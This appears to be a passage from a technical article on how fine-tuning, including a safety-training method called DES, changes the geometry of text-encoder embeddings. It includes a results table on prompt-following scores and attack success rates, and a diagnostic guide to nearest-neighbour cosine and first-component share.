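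Greater loss of spread went with worse images, both across safety methods and across eleven categories of question within DES. Across the categories, loss of accuracy had a correlation of −0.86 with the spread kept and −0.90 with the overlap between each prompt's five nearest neighbours before and after training. With only eleven categories, the difference between these correlations is not meaningful.

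Yousaf and colleagues ran a more useful experiment that changed the geometry directly. They added two penalties to DES, one for losing spread and one for changing the similarities between neighbouring prompts.

| Model | Score for following prompts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3 | 67.6% |
| DES | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| DES, preserving spread | 74.5 | 1.1% |
| DES, preserving local similarities | 76.0 | 1.7% |
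| DES, preserving both | 75.4 | 1.2% |

Preserving local similarities recovered 4.4 of the 4.7 points that DES had lost, compared with 2.9 for preserving spread. This suggests that keeping the right neighbours matters more than keeping the vectors far apart. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the penalty on changed similarities may also keep the encoder closer to the original in other ways, and the table has no error bars.

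Preserving old neighbours is only desirable if they were good to begin with. Training BERT for search ought to replace many of them, so low overlap between old and new neighbours could be evidence of success, whereas it is a warning sign on harmless prompts after safety training. Known pairs of matching texts are a better standard for search training.

### Reading the two numbers together

The table below applies to uncentred nearest-neighbour cosine and centred first-component share, both computed on unscaled vectors. "High" means well above chance for the cosine and at least several per cent for the share. In a comparison before and after fine-tuning, it can also mean a clear rise on the same probe set.

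| Nearest-neighbour cosine | First-component share | Possible causes | What doesn't follow | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Two classes have merged into tight groups; an outlier dimension varies strongly; very long first tokens occur alongside a shared offset | The model has lost useful information or does its task badly | Leave out first tokens and standardise each coordinate. If both numbers stay high, check whether the first component follows task labels, text length or word frequency |
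| High | Low | A shared offset; many tight clusters; duplicates or spelling variants | All the vectors lie in a narrow cone | Remove duplicates, then centre. A fall to the chance level points to an offset, while a value that stays high points to clusters |
| Low | High | A few very long vectors; a direction with several per cent of the variance, too weak to affect most angles | Most of the vectors lie near one line | Scale the vectors to unit length, centre them and measure the share again |
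| Low | Low | Useful, well-spread vectors; whitening; training that pushed matching texts apart; random vectors | The representation is good | Measure neighbour overlap on known pairs, and test the model on the task itself |
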